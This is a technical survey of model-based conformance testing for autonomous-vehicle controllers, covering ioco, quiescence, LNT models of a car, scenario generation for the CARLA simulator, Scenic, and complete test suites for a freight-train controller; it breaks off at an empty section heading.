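# Online conformance testing of autonomous-vehicle control software

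## Control software, formal models and conformance

Conformance testing checks software against a formal model, a description of allowed behaviour with a precise mathematical meaning. A tester, nearly always another program, sends inputs to the software, records the outputs, and compares each one with those the model allows at that point. The testing is black-box, so the tester needs no access to the software's code. The method suits reactive systems, which keep responding to events instead of computing one answer and stopping. *TorX*, Tretmans and Brinksma's account of a Dutch research project that ran from 1998 to 2002, gives embedded systems, communication protocols and process control as examples.

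The software that drives a car is also reactive. It continually receives information about the road and responds with steering, speed and braking commands. Unlike a communication protocol, which exchanges discrete messages, a car moves continuously through traffic, and its actions change what it senses next. Applying the method to a car therefore requires some care in defining the boundaries of the software under test.

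### What reaches the controller and what leaves it

For more than two decades, most engineers built self-driving software as a pipeline. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes its usual stages. Cameras, radar, laser scanners and satellite receivers supply raw data. Localisation matches the data to a map to work out where the car is. Perception picks out objects, estimates their positions and speeds, and marks the area where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning then computes a safe and comfortable path, and a last stage turns that path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

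For testing, a coarser division into perception, decision and action is often enough. *Formally Modeling Autonomous Vehicles in LNT for Simulation and Testing* (Marsso, Mateescu and colleagues, 2022) models a car this way, with a satellite positioning unit and a radar for perception, one component for decision and one for action. The action component first requests an itinerary from the decision component. The decision component gets the car's position from the positioning unit, checks whether the car has arrived, and if not computes a route that avoids streets with obstacles. The itinerary is a list of turns and brakings. The action component carries out the first item if it can, and otherwise waits for the obstacles to move. Whenever the radar reports a change in the car's surroundings, the action component requests a new itinerary.

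The word "controller" covers both decision and action, meaning the part of the software that uses sensor data to choose the route, turns, speed and braking. It takes positions and detected objects as input and outputs driving commands. In open-source driving systems such as Apollo and Autoware, modules exchange this information as messages on named topics, to which any other module can subscribe. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of the perception module publishing bounding boxes around detected objects, which the planning module reads to compute its path. A tester who can publish on that topic can therefore present the controller with a simulated obstacle, without using a camera or a physical obstacle.

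Nebot and Berrio Perez trace a shift from the pipeline to end-to-end systems, in which one neural network takes in sensor data and directly outputs steering angles and acceleration. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with such a network. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes a mixed design that couples Autoware with Alpamayo, an NVIDIA model. Alpamayo processes images from several cameras along with the car's recent motion, and supplies a trajectory in Autoware's format with a written explanation.

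For conformance testing, the two designs differ mostly in their inputs. Both output commands that a tester can compare with a model. But an end-to-end network receives no message reporting an obstacle, so the tester has to show it one in rendered camera images or on a real road. Failing to detect the obstacle and making a bad decision about it then both count as failures of the same system. With either design, a program that Tretmans and Brinksma call the adapter must convert the model's abstract actions, such as "obstacle", into concrete data for the system under test, and convert the system's output back into abstract actions.

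The last complication is feedback. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes a test as closed-loop if the system's actions affect the vehicle's motion and, through it, the next observations. Such a test can run the real driving software in a simulated world or put a physical car in a partly virtual one. In a closed loop, the observations the tester reports must be consistent with the system's earlier actions. For example, once the car brakes, a stationary obstacle ahead must come closer more slowly, or the reported situation is physically impossible.

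### States, actions and silences

Formal models in this field are usually labelled transition systems. A labelled transition system is a tuple ⟨S, Act, →, s₀⟩, where S is a set of states, Act is a set of named actions, → is a set of transitions that each lead from one state to another under one action, and s₀ is the starting state. A trace is a sequence of actions that the system can perform from its starting state. Conformance testing divides the actions into inputs, which the tester supplies, and outputs, which the system under test produces.

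A toy model of a controller needs only three states. The inputs are "obstacle" and "clear", and the outputs are "brake" and "go".

- From *Waiting*, "obstacle" leads to *Blocked*.
- From *Blocked*, "brake" leads back to *Waiting*.
- From *Waiting*, "clear" leads either to *Free* or back to *Waiting*.
- From *Free*, "go" leads back to *Waiting*.

"Clear" has two possible effects by design. When the road is clear, the car may drive off or stay where it is, and the controller determines which. Such models are nondeterministic, meaning that the same inputs can lead to more than one correct behaviour.

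Staying where it is means producing no output, which the theory calls quiescence. A state is quiescent if no output can happen in it, so nothing more will come until the tester provides an input. *Waiting* is quiescent, but *Blocked* and *Free* are not. Testers treat quiescence as observable, write it δ, and record it in traces alongside ordinary outputs. In a plain transition system, a state cannot both allow an output and be quiescent, so "clear" has to lead to two different states. *Talking quiescence* (2012) develops a variant in which the modeller can write silences into the model explicitly, as one permitted behaviour among others.

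*Specification-based test generation with TGV* (Calamé, 2005) lists three causes of silence: the system is waiting for input, it has reached a state from which nothing can happen (a deadlock), or it is looping through invisible internal steps (a livelock). A controller holding the car at a red light looks the same from outside as one whose software has hung, so the tester can only check whether the model allows silence at that moment.

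The tester also has to decide when silence has begun. No finite wait proves that an output will never come, so in practice testers set a time-out. Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues (2025) gave this practice a formal basis in *Time for Quiescence*. Their construction adds one clock to an ordinary transition system and resets it at every visible action. Outputs must come strictly before a chosen limit M, and the tester records silence at exactly M. They proved that an implementation conforms to the untimed model if and only if its timed version conforms to the timed model, and that the tests and verdicts carry over. An engineer can therefore write the simpler, untimed model and still have a sound basis for the time-out.

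A single time limit may not suit a whole car, though, because a braking function should respond within a fraction of a second, while a route planner might reasonably take much longer. Brandán Briones, van den Bos and Gerhold (2026), in *Quiescence in Concert*, consider two components with different natural time-outs. If the tester applies the shorter limit to both, it declares the slow component silent too early and can accept a system that the model does not allow, since a forbidden output may still be on its way. If it applies the longer limit to both, it must wait the full limit every time the fast component is silent. They therefore give each group of outputs its own clock. An input resets all the clocks, because it is a new stimulus to the whole system, but an output resets only the clock of its own group.

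### The ioco relation

A conformance relation defines when an implementation counts as correct with respect to a model. The best known is ioco (input-output conformance), which comes from Jan Tretmans's testing theory and which Brandán Briones and her colleagues call the de facto standard for nondeterministic systems. In *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems*, Tretmans (1996) presented two ways of generating tests, each with its own relation. The first assumes, as most earlier theory had, that the system and its environment interact symmetrically, so an action happens only when both take part. The second separates inputs from outputs, and ioco belongs to this line. This separation suits a car better because the controller cannot block inputs such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

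For an implementation *i* and a model *m*, the definition is:

*i* **ioco** *m* if and only if, for every trace σ of *m* (silences included), out(*i* after σ) ⊆ out(*m* after σ).

Here "*m* after σ" is the set of states the model may be in once σ has happened. There can be several because of nondeterminism. "out" is the set of all outputs possible in those states, plus δ if at least one of the states is quiescent. After any behaviour that the model allows, the implementation may therefore show only outputs or silences that the model also allows.

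The definition of ioco assumes that the implementation behaves like some transition system, unknown to the tester, that accepts every input at all times. The model does not have to accept every input. Where it has no transition for an input, its traces stop, and ioco does not restrict what the implementation does after that input.

### Braking and driving off, worked by hand

The toy model's sets are small enough to write out. At the start, the model is in *Waiting* and allows only silence. After "obstacle" it is in *Blocked* and allows only "brake". After "clear" it may be in *Free* or in *Waiting*, so it allows "go" or silence. The table compares these sets with what three imaginary controllers do.

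| After | The model allows | Controller that ignores obstacles | Controller that never drives off | Controller that brakes at everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | silence | silence | silence | silence |
| "obstacle" | "brake" | silence | "brake" | "brake" |
| "clear" | "go" or silence | "go" | silence | "brake" |
| Conforms? | | no | yes | no |

The controller that ignores obstacles fails because {δ} is not a subset of {brake}. This verdict depends on counting silence, written δ, as an observation. Without δ, the controller's set of outputs after "obstacle" would be empty. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, a controller that did nothing would conform to any model. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) explains that quiescence was introduced to reject trivial implementations that never show an output.

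The controller that never drives off conforms. It brakes whenever it should, and after "clear" it is silent, so its output set {δ} is a subset of the model's {go, δ}. Because ioco requires inclusion, not equality, an implementation may leave out behaviour that the model permits, as long as it adds none. The toy model is therefore a tolerable specification of a safe car but not of a useful one, since a car that stays parked for ever satisfies it.

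A modeller who wants the car to move has to make the model require it. For example, "clear" could lead from *Waiting* either to *Free* or to a new silent state, *Patient*. From *Patient*, "obstacle" would lead to *Blocked* as before, and a second "clear" would lead only to *Free*. In the trace "clear", silence, "clear", the silence rules out *Free*, so the model must be in *Patient* before the second "clear" and allows only "go" after it. The controller that never drives off fails because it stays silent after the second "clear".

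The same example explains why the traces in the definition include silences. Calamé compares ioco with a weaker relation, ioconf, which considers only traces without recorded silences. Suppose the amended model can also accept a second "clear" before it outputs "go", and then returns to *Waiting*. After "clear", "clear" with no silence recorded, the model may be in *Waiting* or in *Free*, so silence is acceptable and the parked car conforms again under ioconf. It does not conform under ioco, because the silence recorded between the two inputs shows which path the model took.

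Models can also be too strict by accident. In the toy model, "brake" leads back to *Waiting*, where only silence is allowed. A controller that repeats its braking command ten times a second, as real ones may, would fail at the second "brake" even though the car has no fault. The modeller can add a transition for the repeats, or the adapter can merge them into one action. The model also has no transition for a "clear" that arrives after "obstacle" but before "brake". A controller that accelerates in that case still conforms, because ioco doesn't cover traces outside the model.

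A conformance test checks a controller only against what the model requires, and only on the inputs the controller received. Shin describes a perception module that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow because of glare, and a planner whose rule is to drive through shadows. The planner follows its specification, and the car hits the pedestrian. A conformance test of the planner alone would correctly pass it. The fault is in how the two parts work together, so a tester can find it only by testing a larger system or using a model that covers uncertain perceptions.

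### Verdicts

A test explores a small part of the model and produces a verdict. The verdict is fail if the system produces an output, or a silence, that the model does not allow after the trace so far, and pass if the run ends without such an output or silence. Many testers also want a run to reach a particular situation, such as a near-collision, which they describe in a test purpose. They then need a third verdict, inconclusive, for runs in which the system did nothing wrong but the situation never occurred. Suppose the purpose is to see the toy car drive off. The tester sends "clear" and the controller stays silent. The original model allows this silence, but the tester has learned nothing about how the car drives off. Tretmans and Brinksma formally define whether a run hits or misses its objective independently of whether the system behaved correctly.

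Test generation based on ioco has been proven sound and exhaustive. Soundness means that any implementation that fails a test does not conform. Exhaustiveness means that every non-conforming implementation fails at least one test in the full suite. Tretmans and Brinksma note that for almost any realistic system, the full suite contains infinitely many tests. Testers can therefore run only a finite selection, which is still sound but no longer exhaustive.

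So a fail is stronger evidence than a pass. A fail shows that the controller does not conform to the model, provided that the adapter translated correctly and the time-out was long enough. A pass covers only one run, and a nondeterministic controller may fail the same test next time. The choice of tests therefore matters a great deal, but the model is of limited help in making it. The model defines which behaviour is allowed, but testers need another source of information about which behaviour matters most or is most likely to be faulty.

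### Two meanings of "online" and "offline"

A tester can make this selection before or during the run, and the terms for these two approaches cause much confusion.

An offline conformance-testing tool, such as the TGV generator that Calamé describes, computes complete tests from the model before the run. An online tool, such as the TorX tool built in the Dutch project, computes each step during the run. TorX computes only the inputs it could send next and the outputs that would be correct next. It then either sends an input or waits for an output and checks it, and repeats the process.

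Researchers who test neural networks use "offline" and "online" in a different sense. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, call a test offline when the network receives data produced without its involvement. The data is typically video from a human-driven car, with the driver's steering angle recorded for each frame. The network predicts an angle for every frame, and the testers measure the average error. A test is online when the network's outputs feed back into its environment, usually a simulator, and the testers look for violations of requirements, such as collisions. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, use the words in the same way for systems that pool sensor data from several vehicles. The practitioners in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*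 (2025) instead speak of open-loop and closed-loop testing, which is clearer. One of them remarked that without feedback it is hard to measure how a perception error affects downstream modules.

A test can be offline in one sense and online in the other. Marsso and colleagues derived test cases from a formal model and translated them into traffic scenarios for a driving simulator. A conformance tester would call such a test offline, because the test case existed before the run, but a neural-network tester would call it online if the car's software drives in the simulation. The phrase "on the fly" is also ambiguous. Tretmans and Brinksma use it for tests that a tool derives during execution, whereas Marsso and colleagues use it for a tool that produces test cases for later translation into scenarios.

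From here on, "online" and "offline" have only their conformance-testing sense, and the other contrast is described as recorded data versus closed-loop driving. Keeping the terms separate matters because the two contrasts bear on different choices in test design. If closed-loop driving exposes faults that recorded data does not, that is a reason to let the controller drive during a test, but it is not evidence that a tester should choose inputs during the run, because prepared tests can also run in a closed loop.

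There are three competing ways to use a formal model to check a car's controller. A tester can compute the tests before the run, choose each input during the run based on the outputs so far, or leave the inputs alone and have a monitor check the controller against a specification while the car drives. The case for each depends on four disputed points. It is unclear how often choosing inputs during the run finds faults that prepared tests miss, and whether a tester that has to compute between steps can keep up with a controller that does not wait for it. Researchers also disagree about when a mismatch between controller and model counts as a fault, since real speeds and steering angles never match a model exactly and some conformance relations therefore allow a tolerance. Most of these tests take place in simulators, so all three approaches also depend on whether simulator results hold for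 a real car.

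## Formal models of a car and the scenarios derived from them

The three-state toy controller was small enough to draw by hand, but for a whole car in traffic, modellers write a program and use a tool to compute the states. Marsso and colleagues wrote two such programs in LNT, a language for modelling parallel processes that exchange messages. LNT looks much like ordinary code, and the CADP verification toolbox can compile it into a labelled transition system. Messages pass through named gates, only when all the processes that share the gate are ready for them. Each exchange becomes one action in the transition system.

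One model covers how the car finds its way through a town, and the other covers what its sensors detect on a small stretch of road.

### A model of control

The control model represents the map as a directed graph. Crossroads are nodes and streets are edges, with a separate edge for each direction of travel. The example map has 22 such streets. Marsso and colleagues count 8 crossroads, but their code numbers them from 0 to 8, which gives nine in a three-by-three layout. A car or an obstacle always occupies a whole street, and a collision occurs when the car enters a street that already contains an obstacle.

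The car's GPS, radar, decision and action components each run as a process. Outside the car, a map manager tracks the true positions, and each obstacle has its own process. One cycle of messages runs as follows, with gate names in capitals.

1. The action component requests a route (REQUEST_PATH) and sends along the list of streets where the radar has detected obstacles.
2. The decision component gets the car's position from the GPS (REQUEST_POSITION, CURRENT_POSITION).
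3. If the car has arrived, the decision component signals ARRIVAL and the scenario ends. Otherwise it returns a route that avoids the listed streets (CURRENT_PATH).
4. The action component carries out the first turn on the route (CAR_MOVE).
5. The map manager works out which street the car is now on. If there is an obstacle on it, the result is a COLLISION and the scenario ends. If not, the map manager sends the new position to the GPS (UPDATE_POSITION), and sends the radar any obstacles on the streets that the car could enter next (UPDATE_GRID).
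6. If this differs from what the radar had before, the radar informs the action component (CURRENT_GRID), which abandons the rest of its route and goes back to step 1. If nothing has changed, the action component carries on with the next turn.

Each obstacle follows a list of moves. In each move, it leaves the map, turns into a particular street, or randomly either leaves or turns into any street it can reach. If its next street is occupied, it waits. The lists have a fixed length to keep the model small. The published example has two obstacles, a baby and a cyclist, and each makes a single random move after it appears.

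Even this produces 59,781 states and 179,884 transitions, which CADP generates in about a minute on an ordinary laptop. The processes run in parallel, so their messages can occur in many different orders, and each order adds states. CADP then merges states that are strongly bisimilar, meaning that each can match every action of the other and the states they reach are also strongly bisimilar. This reduces the model to 13,305 states and 28,601 transitions without changing its behaviour.

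Marsso and colleagues describe two properties they checked on this model. The first is that the car's position stays consistent. If the GPS places the car on a street and the car then makes a move, the next position sent to the GPS must be the street that move leads to. The formula for this property stores the old street, the move and the new street in variables, and forbids every sequence in which the three do not fit the map.

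The second property is that every run ends with the car arriving, the car colliding, or the obstacles running out of moves. The formula rules out infinite runs that contain none of these endings. It doesn't rule out runs that get stuck, because those are finite, and Marsso and colleagues note that the model must also be free of deadlocks, which takes a separate check. They mention one deadlock, in which obstacles that have finished moving block every possible route, but by then the obstacles have run out of moves, which is one of the three endings.

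Neither property requires the car to avoid collisions, and in some runs of the model it collides. At step 4, the action component may have a turn to carry out while a new message from the radar is waiting. According to a comment in the code, the radar's message should take priority, but the model allows either to be handled first. The car can therefore turn into a street just after an obstacle has entered it. Under ioco, a controller that collides in these circumstances would conform. A modeller who wants it to fail has to enforce the priority in the model or count collisions as failures under a separate rule.

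### A model of perception

The perception model replaces the graph with a grid of ten by ten cells, each of which is free, holds the car, or holds an obstacle. Each obstacle has a size, a direction, a speed of up to three cells per move, and a transparency flag. Sensors can detect objects behind a transparent obstacle, such as a pedestrian or a pole, but not behind a building or another car. The car has no controller in this model and follows a list of moves fixed in advance. Obstacles never move onto an occupied cell, so collisions happen only when the car moves onto a cell that holds an obstacle.

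After every move of the car, the model computes a second grid for the car's laser scanner (LiDAR). This sensor grid is five by five cells, with the car in the middle. A cell can be free, occupied by something opaque, occupied by something transparent, or unknown. Cells are unknown if they lie off the map or behind an opaque obstacle. For example, a van directly in front of the car hides three cells in the row beyond it. Two further codes mark cells that were free in the previous grid and are now occupied, which helps to detect movement. Because the grid moves with the car, a parked vehicle can also be marked this way when the car drives towards it.

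In *Using Formal Conformance Testing to Generate Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Horel, Laugier and colleagues (2022) used this model to generate scenarios for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They treated the sensor grid as the ideal output of a perception algorithm, so a tester can compare it with the real algorithm's output for the same scene.

The first simulations by Horel and colleagues looked wrong because the actors moved in separate jumps. LNT allows only one action at a time, so if a pedestrian and two cars all move in the same second, the transition system contains their moves one after another, in every possible order. The researchers therefore added a scheduler, a process that emits a special action called TICK and makes every actor move once between consecutive ticks. Staying put counts as a move. The simulator can then carry out all the moves between two ticks in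 parallel, which looks like normal traffic.

The scheduler also makes the model smaller by allowing only one of the six orders in which three actors could take their turns. The car always goes last because its arrival or collision ends the scenario, and the obstacles must be able to complete their moves in the simulator first.

A further process restricts random moves. In the published example, an obstacle within two cells of the car can move freely, but one farther away can only move towards the car. The sensor grid also has a range of two cells, so the restriction steers obstacles to where the scanner can detect them.

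Random obstacle moves still make the models much larger. In the configurations that Horel and colleagues built, a crossroads with two obstacles on fixed paths had between 1,848 and 4,860 states after minimization. When both obstacles could move at random, it had 111,401. The largest model, in which three obstacles made a total of 23 moves, had 345,166 states and took just over two hours to generate and minimize.

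### Why there are two models

| | Control model | Perception model |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 22 directed streets | 10 × 10 cells |
| Space an actor takes up | a whole street | one or more cells |
| The car's moves | worked out by the decision component | a fixed list |
| What the sensors supply | which of the next streets are occupied | a 5 × 5 grid with hidden cells |
| LNT code | 881 lines | 1,059 lines, plus 161 for the example scene |
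| States, with two obstacles | 59,781 | 27,168 |
| States after minimization | 13,305 | 14,595 |

A route planner needs a map with many streets, but it can ignore a cyclist's exact position on a street. For a laser scanner, that position matters, as do the size of nearby objects and what they hide, but the rest of the town does not. A single model with both a full street map and a fine grid would have far more states than a model with only one of them. This is partly why Marsso and colleagues left most of the car's components out of the perception model.

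The control model is too simple to represent a near miss, because it treats two actors as having collided exactly when they are on the same street. The perception model can represent near misses, but it omits rules for when the car should brake or turn, so a tester cannot use it to judge a controller's decisions.

### From a test purpose to scenarios

A model describes everything that can happen in a scene, and most of it is uneventful, so testers use a test purpose to select the behaviour they want to test. For example, the purpose "collision with pedestrian" is an automaton with two states. It stays in the first until the action COLLISION occurs with the pedestrian as the obstacle, then moves to the second, which has a label meaning "accept". The purpose does not restrict what happens before the collision.

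The published crossroads scene illustrates this selection. Here the grid's columns and rows are numbered from 0 to 9. The pedestrian starts in column 2, row 3, and walks right, one cell per tick. The car starts in column 6, row 9, waits, and then drives up the grid two cells per tick. Another car drives ahead of it and can be ignored here. The pedestrian needs four ticks to reach column 6, and the car needs three ticks of driving to reach row 3, so they collide on the fourth tick if the car waits for exactly one. But the model also allows obstacles to stand still, and if the pedestrian does so for one tick on the way, the car reaches the crossing point first and there is no collision. The model includes both runs, but only the one with the collision satisfies the purpose.

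The TESTOR tool, built on CADP, takes a model and a test purpose and computes a graph that Horel and colleagues call a complete test graph. This graph contains every sequence of actions in the model that leads to the accepting state. Individual tests are then extracted from it. For one crossroads scene with a pedestrian and a second car, the model had 4,860 states and the graph for a collision with the pedestrian had 177, partly because actions that the simulator does not need were hidden.

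When obstacles move at random, the test purpose also determines their paths. The tool finds the combinations of moves that bring a pedestrian and a car together, so the modeller does not have to work them out. Horel and colleagues used the same method with test purposes for a collision with another car, a safe arrival, and the scanner detecting an obstacle right beside the car.

Each generated test ends in "pass" when the run reaches the accepting state, even if the situation the tester wants to observe is the opposite of what the car should do. When that situation is "collision with pedestrian", a pass means that the car hit the pedestrian.

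The method guarantees that every scenario reaches the chosen situation in the model, and that the scenarios together use every transition in the test graph. Horel and colleagues also write that the tests cover all possible executions exercising the chosen feature. This claim is stronger, because a set of runs can use every transition without including every path through the graph. Both guarantees apply only to the model, so no scenario will include, for example, a pedestrian who stops halfway between two cells, which the model does not represent.

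The models also contain no probabilities. LNT's choice operator lists possible events without their likelihoods, so a rare accident has the same status as a common one. In *Assessing Test Scenarios for Autonomous Driving Using Probabilistic Model Checking*, Horel, Ledent and colleagues (2025) address this by computing measures such as the probabilities of collision and arrival, and the duration, for variants of a scenario. Testers can use these measures to choose which scenarios are worth running.

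### Scenarios as probabilistic programs

Engineers in the self-driving industry more commonly program scenarios directly in specialised languages (*Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, 2026). One is Scenic, which Fremont, Kim and colleagues describe in detail in *Scenic* (2020). Marsso and colleagues considered Scenic but chose LNT because they wanted to demonstrate formal verification and model-based testing.

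A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. The line `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the viewpoint and up to 10 metres to either side, with every position in that rectangle equally likely. The programmer can add requirements, such as that the car can see the viewpoint. Some requirements apply by default, such as the rule that objects must not overlap. The programmer can also make a requirement soft, so that it holds with at least a given probability.

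To produce a scene, Scenic draws random values, checks the requirements, and starts again if any of them fails, a method called rejection sampling. This gives exactly the distribution the program defines, but it can be slow, and it never finishes if the requirements have zero probability of being met. Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds. They also reduce the number of attempts by first ruling out positions that cannot meet the requirements. For example, a car that has to run a red light within ten seconds must start close enough to a junction to reach it in that time. Other tools instead use a solver to search for values that satisfy all the requirements.

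Scenic programs can also describe behaviour over time. At each time step, Scenic reads the state of the simulation and chooses the next action of each road user it controls. In one published example, a driver begins to brake when a pedestrian comes within a distance drawn once at random between 4 and 7 metres, and then brakes with a slightly different force at every step. In another, a car waits until the car under test is within 15 metres and then starts to drive.

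A pedestrian in a Scenic scenario can wait for the car under test. This is an important difference from the scenarios of Horel and colleagues, which are fixed sequences of moves. If the car slows down early in one of those, the pedestrian has crossed before it arrives.

Scenic guarantees that every scene it produces meets the hard requirements and that, over many samples, each kind of scene appears as often as the program implies. It does not guarantee that a particular situation will appear. If a dangerous combination of positions has a probability of one in a thousand, there is about a 37% chance that a thousand independent samples will not include it. With a test graph, a tester would be certain to get that combination, provided that the model contained it and the test purpose specified it.

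Scenic also has no built-in notion of correct driving. Fremont and colleagues connect it to VerifAI, a tool that monitors simulations for violations of a separate specification and can use the results of earlier runs to search for worse violations. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver* that such a search can find counterexamples but gives no probability that the system behaves correctly. Their extension of Scenic provides one by testing some components in simulation, proving properties of others, and combining the results. For an emergency braking system, the aim is to show, at a given level of confidence, that the car keeps a minimum distance in at least a given share of cases. The probability holds for the distribution written in the Scenic program, so it applies to the road only as far as that distribution resembles real traffic.

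*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It starts from a driving rule written in temporal logic, such as keeping a safe distance while overtaking a bicycle, and lists the distinct arrangements of road users that would make the rule apply, up to a chosen number. For example, if a rule applies when either of two conditions is true, the tool creates separate cases for the first alone, the second alone, and both together. It then uses Scenic to build a starting scene for each case, and during the run it adjusts the speed of the other vehicles to keep them near the car under test.

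In experiments with two driving agents, this method achieved more than twice the coverage of the best of three alternatives on the finest of three measures, and 75% more on the coarsest. It matched the best alternative's coverage with a sixth of the simulations. These results suggest that deriving scenarios systematically from a specification considerably reduces the number of simulations needed. However, the method does not ensure that each situation occurs, because the tool sets the route of the car under test but does not control how it drives.

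### What testing a controller would take

Horel and colleagues treated every actor's moves, including the car's, as inputs. The system under test was the simulator, and the outputs were what it reported, such as the sensor grid, a collision or an arrival. This is sensible for testing perception, because the scanner's software has to handle any path the car takes, but it leaves no decisions to a controller.

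Testing a controller requires modelling the car's moves as outputs. The tester then controls only the other road users, and a collision in the model may never happen in the test run because a good controller will brake. The tester also needs to know which moves are acceptable after each observation, which requires a decision component like the one in the control model and a map as precise as the one in the perception model.

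Marsso and colleagues planned to unify their two models and derive more refined test cases and simulator scenarios from the result. As future work, they intended to use both for online conformance testing of the control component.

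## The case for generating tests before the run

When a test is computed before the run, engineers can read and correct it before the vehicle moves, show it to an inspector, and run it again on later versions of the software. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, point out that DO-178C, the standard for safety-critical aircraft software, requires engineers to trace each test back to the requirements it checks, even if they have shown that the code matches a correct model. With a prepared suite, engineers can establish these links in advance and see which requirements have no test.

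A prepared suite also has known coverage, because a tool can count which parts of the model the suite exercises before anyone runs it. Generating the suite can take all night, because no moving car depends on the tool for its next input.

### From a model to 9,700 scenarios

Horel and colleagues relied on all of this. They modelled ten traffic scenes and paired each with one or more test purposes, such as a collision with a pedestrian. The rest of the process has five steps.

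1. The TESTOR tool computes the complete test graph from the model and the test purpose.
2. A second program extracts individual tests from the graph until every transition in it belongs to at least one test.
3. A script reads each test line by line and records the starting position and the moves of every road user.
4. Another program turns this record into a behaviour tree, a structure of nested commands that controls the road users in the CARLA simulator.
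5. CARLA runs the scenario. The road users pass through a series of waypoints, and feedback controllers smooth the jumps between grid cells into plausible motion.

Writing the models and setting up matching scenes in CARLA takes manual work, but these five steps are automatic.

The second step is necessary because the tester can often choose between several moves, and each test can follow only one. Suppose a pedestrian can step in three directions at one moment and in three directions at a later one, and the paths meet in between. There are nine combinations, but three tests are enough to cover every transition.

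| Scene | Test purpose | States in the test graph | Tests | Extraction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | collision with a car | 67 | 3 | 1 s |
| Crossing, fixed paths | collision with the pedestrian | 177 | 48 | 680 s |
| Crossing, random moves | collision with the pedestrian | 2,667 | 1,668 | 24,128 s |
| Near misses with three obstacles | safe arrival | 16,385 | 3,603 | 50,400 s |

Horel and colleagues obtained 9,700 scenarios from fourteen pairs of scene and purpose. The extraction times add up to about 38 hours on a server, or roughly 14 seconds per scenario. Computing the test graph from an existing model took only three or four seconds, so extraction accounted for nearly all the computing time after the model was built.

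They also made the runs repeatable. Every simulation step covered the same amount of simulated time, and the program controlling the road users finished its part of each step before the next one began.

### When the controller makes the moves

In these scenarios, the car's moves are inputs and no state in the models allows two different outputs, so every test is a sequence without branches. When a controller drives the car, the car's moves become outputs, and more than one may be correct.

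The three-state brake/go model shows how a test prepared in advance can be inconclusive. Suppose the test purpose is for the car to drive off and then brake for an obstacle. The obvious test is to send "clear", expect "go", send "obstacle" and expect "brake". If the controller answers "clear" with "brake", it correctly fails. But the model also allows the controller to stay silent after "clear". The prepared sequence has no next step for that case, so the run ends inconclusively.

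A better test handles both responses. After "go" it continues as before, and after silence it sends "clear" again. The amended model requires the car to drive off at the second "clear", so the controller must then output "go" or fail the test. A tool can compute this whole test in advance, and the test never ends inconclusively. In the original model, the car may stay silent forever, so a prepared test can only repeat "clear" a set number of times and then stop without a conclusive result.

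Prepared tests can therefore branch, but the number of possible runs grows quickly. If a controller has two acceptable responses at each of ten moments, there are 1,024 possible runs. A tool can often greatly reduce the work by merging runs that lead to the same state of the model, but it still has to work out what to do after responses that the controller may never give. This is one reason some tools leave that work until the run.

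### A complete suite for a train controller

If every input has exactly one correct response, the difficulty disappears and prepared tests can offer a very strong guarantee. Eder and colleagues demonstrate this on the controller of an autonomous freight train. The controller receives position readings, the point up to which the train may travel, a signal for obstacles on the track and a few other values. In each cycle, typically a tenth of a second, it chooses whether to accelerate, coast or brake.

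Positions and speeds are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible inputs, but the controller's decisions depend on a limited number of conditions, such as whether the train is above its maximum speed, or whether it would overshoot its destination if it began to brake in the next cycle. Eder and colleagues list the combinations of conditions that can be true at the same time, which gives 28 input classes. In one class, for example, the power is off and the other inputs can have any value. All inputs in a class should have the same effect, so one of them can represent the rest.

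The controller then becomes a finite machine with 28 inputs, three outputs and six states. A known algorithm, the H-method, generates the tests. Each test brings the machine into a state, applies an input, and then applies another to check which state the machine has moved to. Every state is at most two steps from the start, so the longest tests have four steps. Six states and 28 inputs make 168 combinations, and checking where each one leads takes about 600 tests.

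Such a suite is complete, meaning sound and exhaustive. It checks whether the controller is equivalent to the model, which is a stricter requirement than ioco, and a train that never left the station would fail it.

A full suite for ioco usually contains infinitely many tests. This one is finite because it rests on two assumptions: the software has no more states than the tester supposes, and it bases its decisions on the same conditions as the model. If a programmer added a counter that made the controller ignore obstacles after braking a thousand times, no four-step test would reveal it. Eder and colleagues propose checking both assumptions by analysing the source code, which they say must be available for safety-critical software anyway. Their method is therefore not purely black-box. Knowing the number of states also keeps the suite small, because its size grows exponentially with the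 number of extra states the tester must allow for.

The method suits systems with unlimited inputs but few outputs. Eder and colleagues mention airbag controllers as another example, and an emergency brake that is either on or off might also qualify. A path planner that outputs a continuous steering angle fits less easily. An end-to-end neural network fits even less well, because its code contains no list of conditions from which to derive the classes.

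Even for the train, Eder and colleagues advise against using complete suites to test the whole system. A tester can feed the values in one of their four-step tests to a software module one after another, but a real train can't follow them because it would have to jump to its destination. In the first step, the tester switches the controller on far from the destination, and the controller should accelerate the train. In the second, the train is at its destination and still moving, so the controller should brake. In the third, the train is stationary and far from the destination again. In the fourth, it is moving at one metre per second, and the test ends while it is still gathering speed.

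The algorithm produces such sequences because it searches for the shortest route to each state, which often passes through exceptional situations, such as a wrong position reading. It also has to restart the controller repeatedly to try every input, whereas a useful test of a whole train is longer and ends somewhere sensible, such as at the destination. The input classes contain no physics, so they don't help to find realistic values. Timing also matters, because on a real train the third step can begin only after the tester has observed that the train is at a standstill. Eder and colleagues conclude that module tests cannot in general be combined into system tests, and for whole systems they propose calculating each step during the run.

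### Scripted traffic around a self-driving agent

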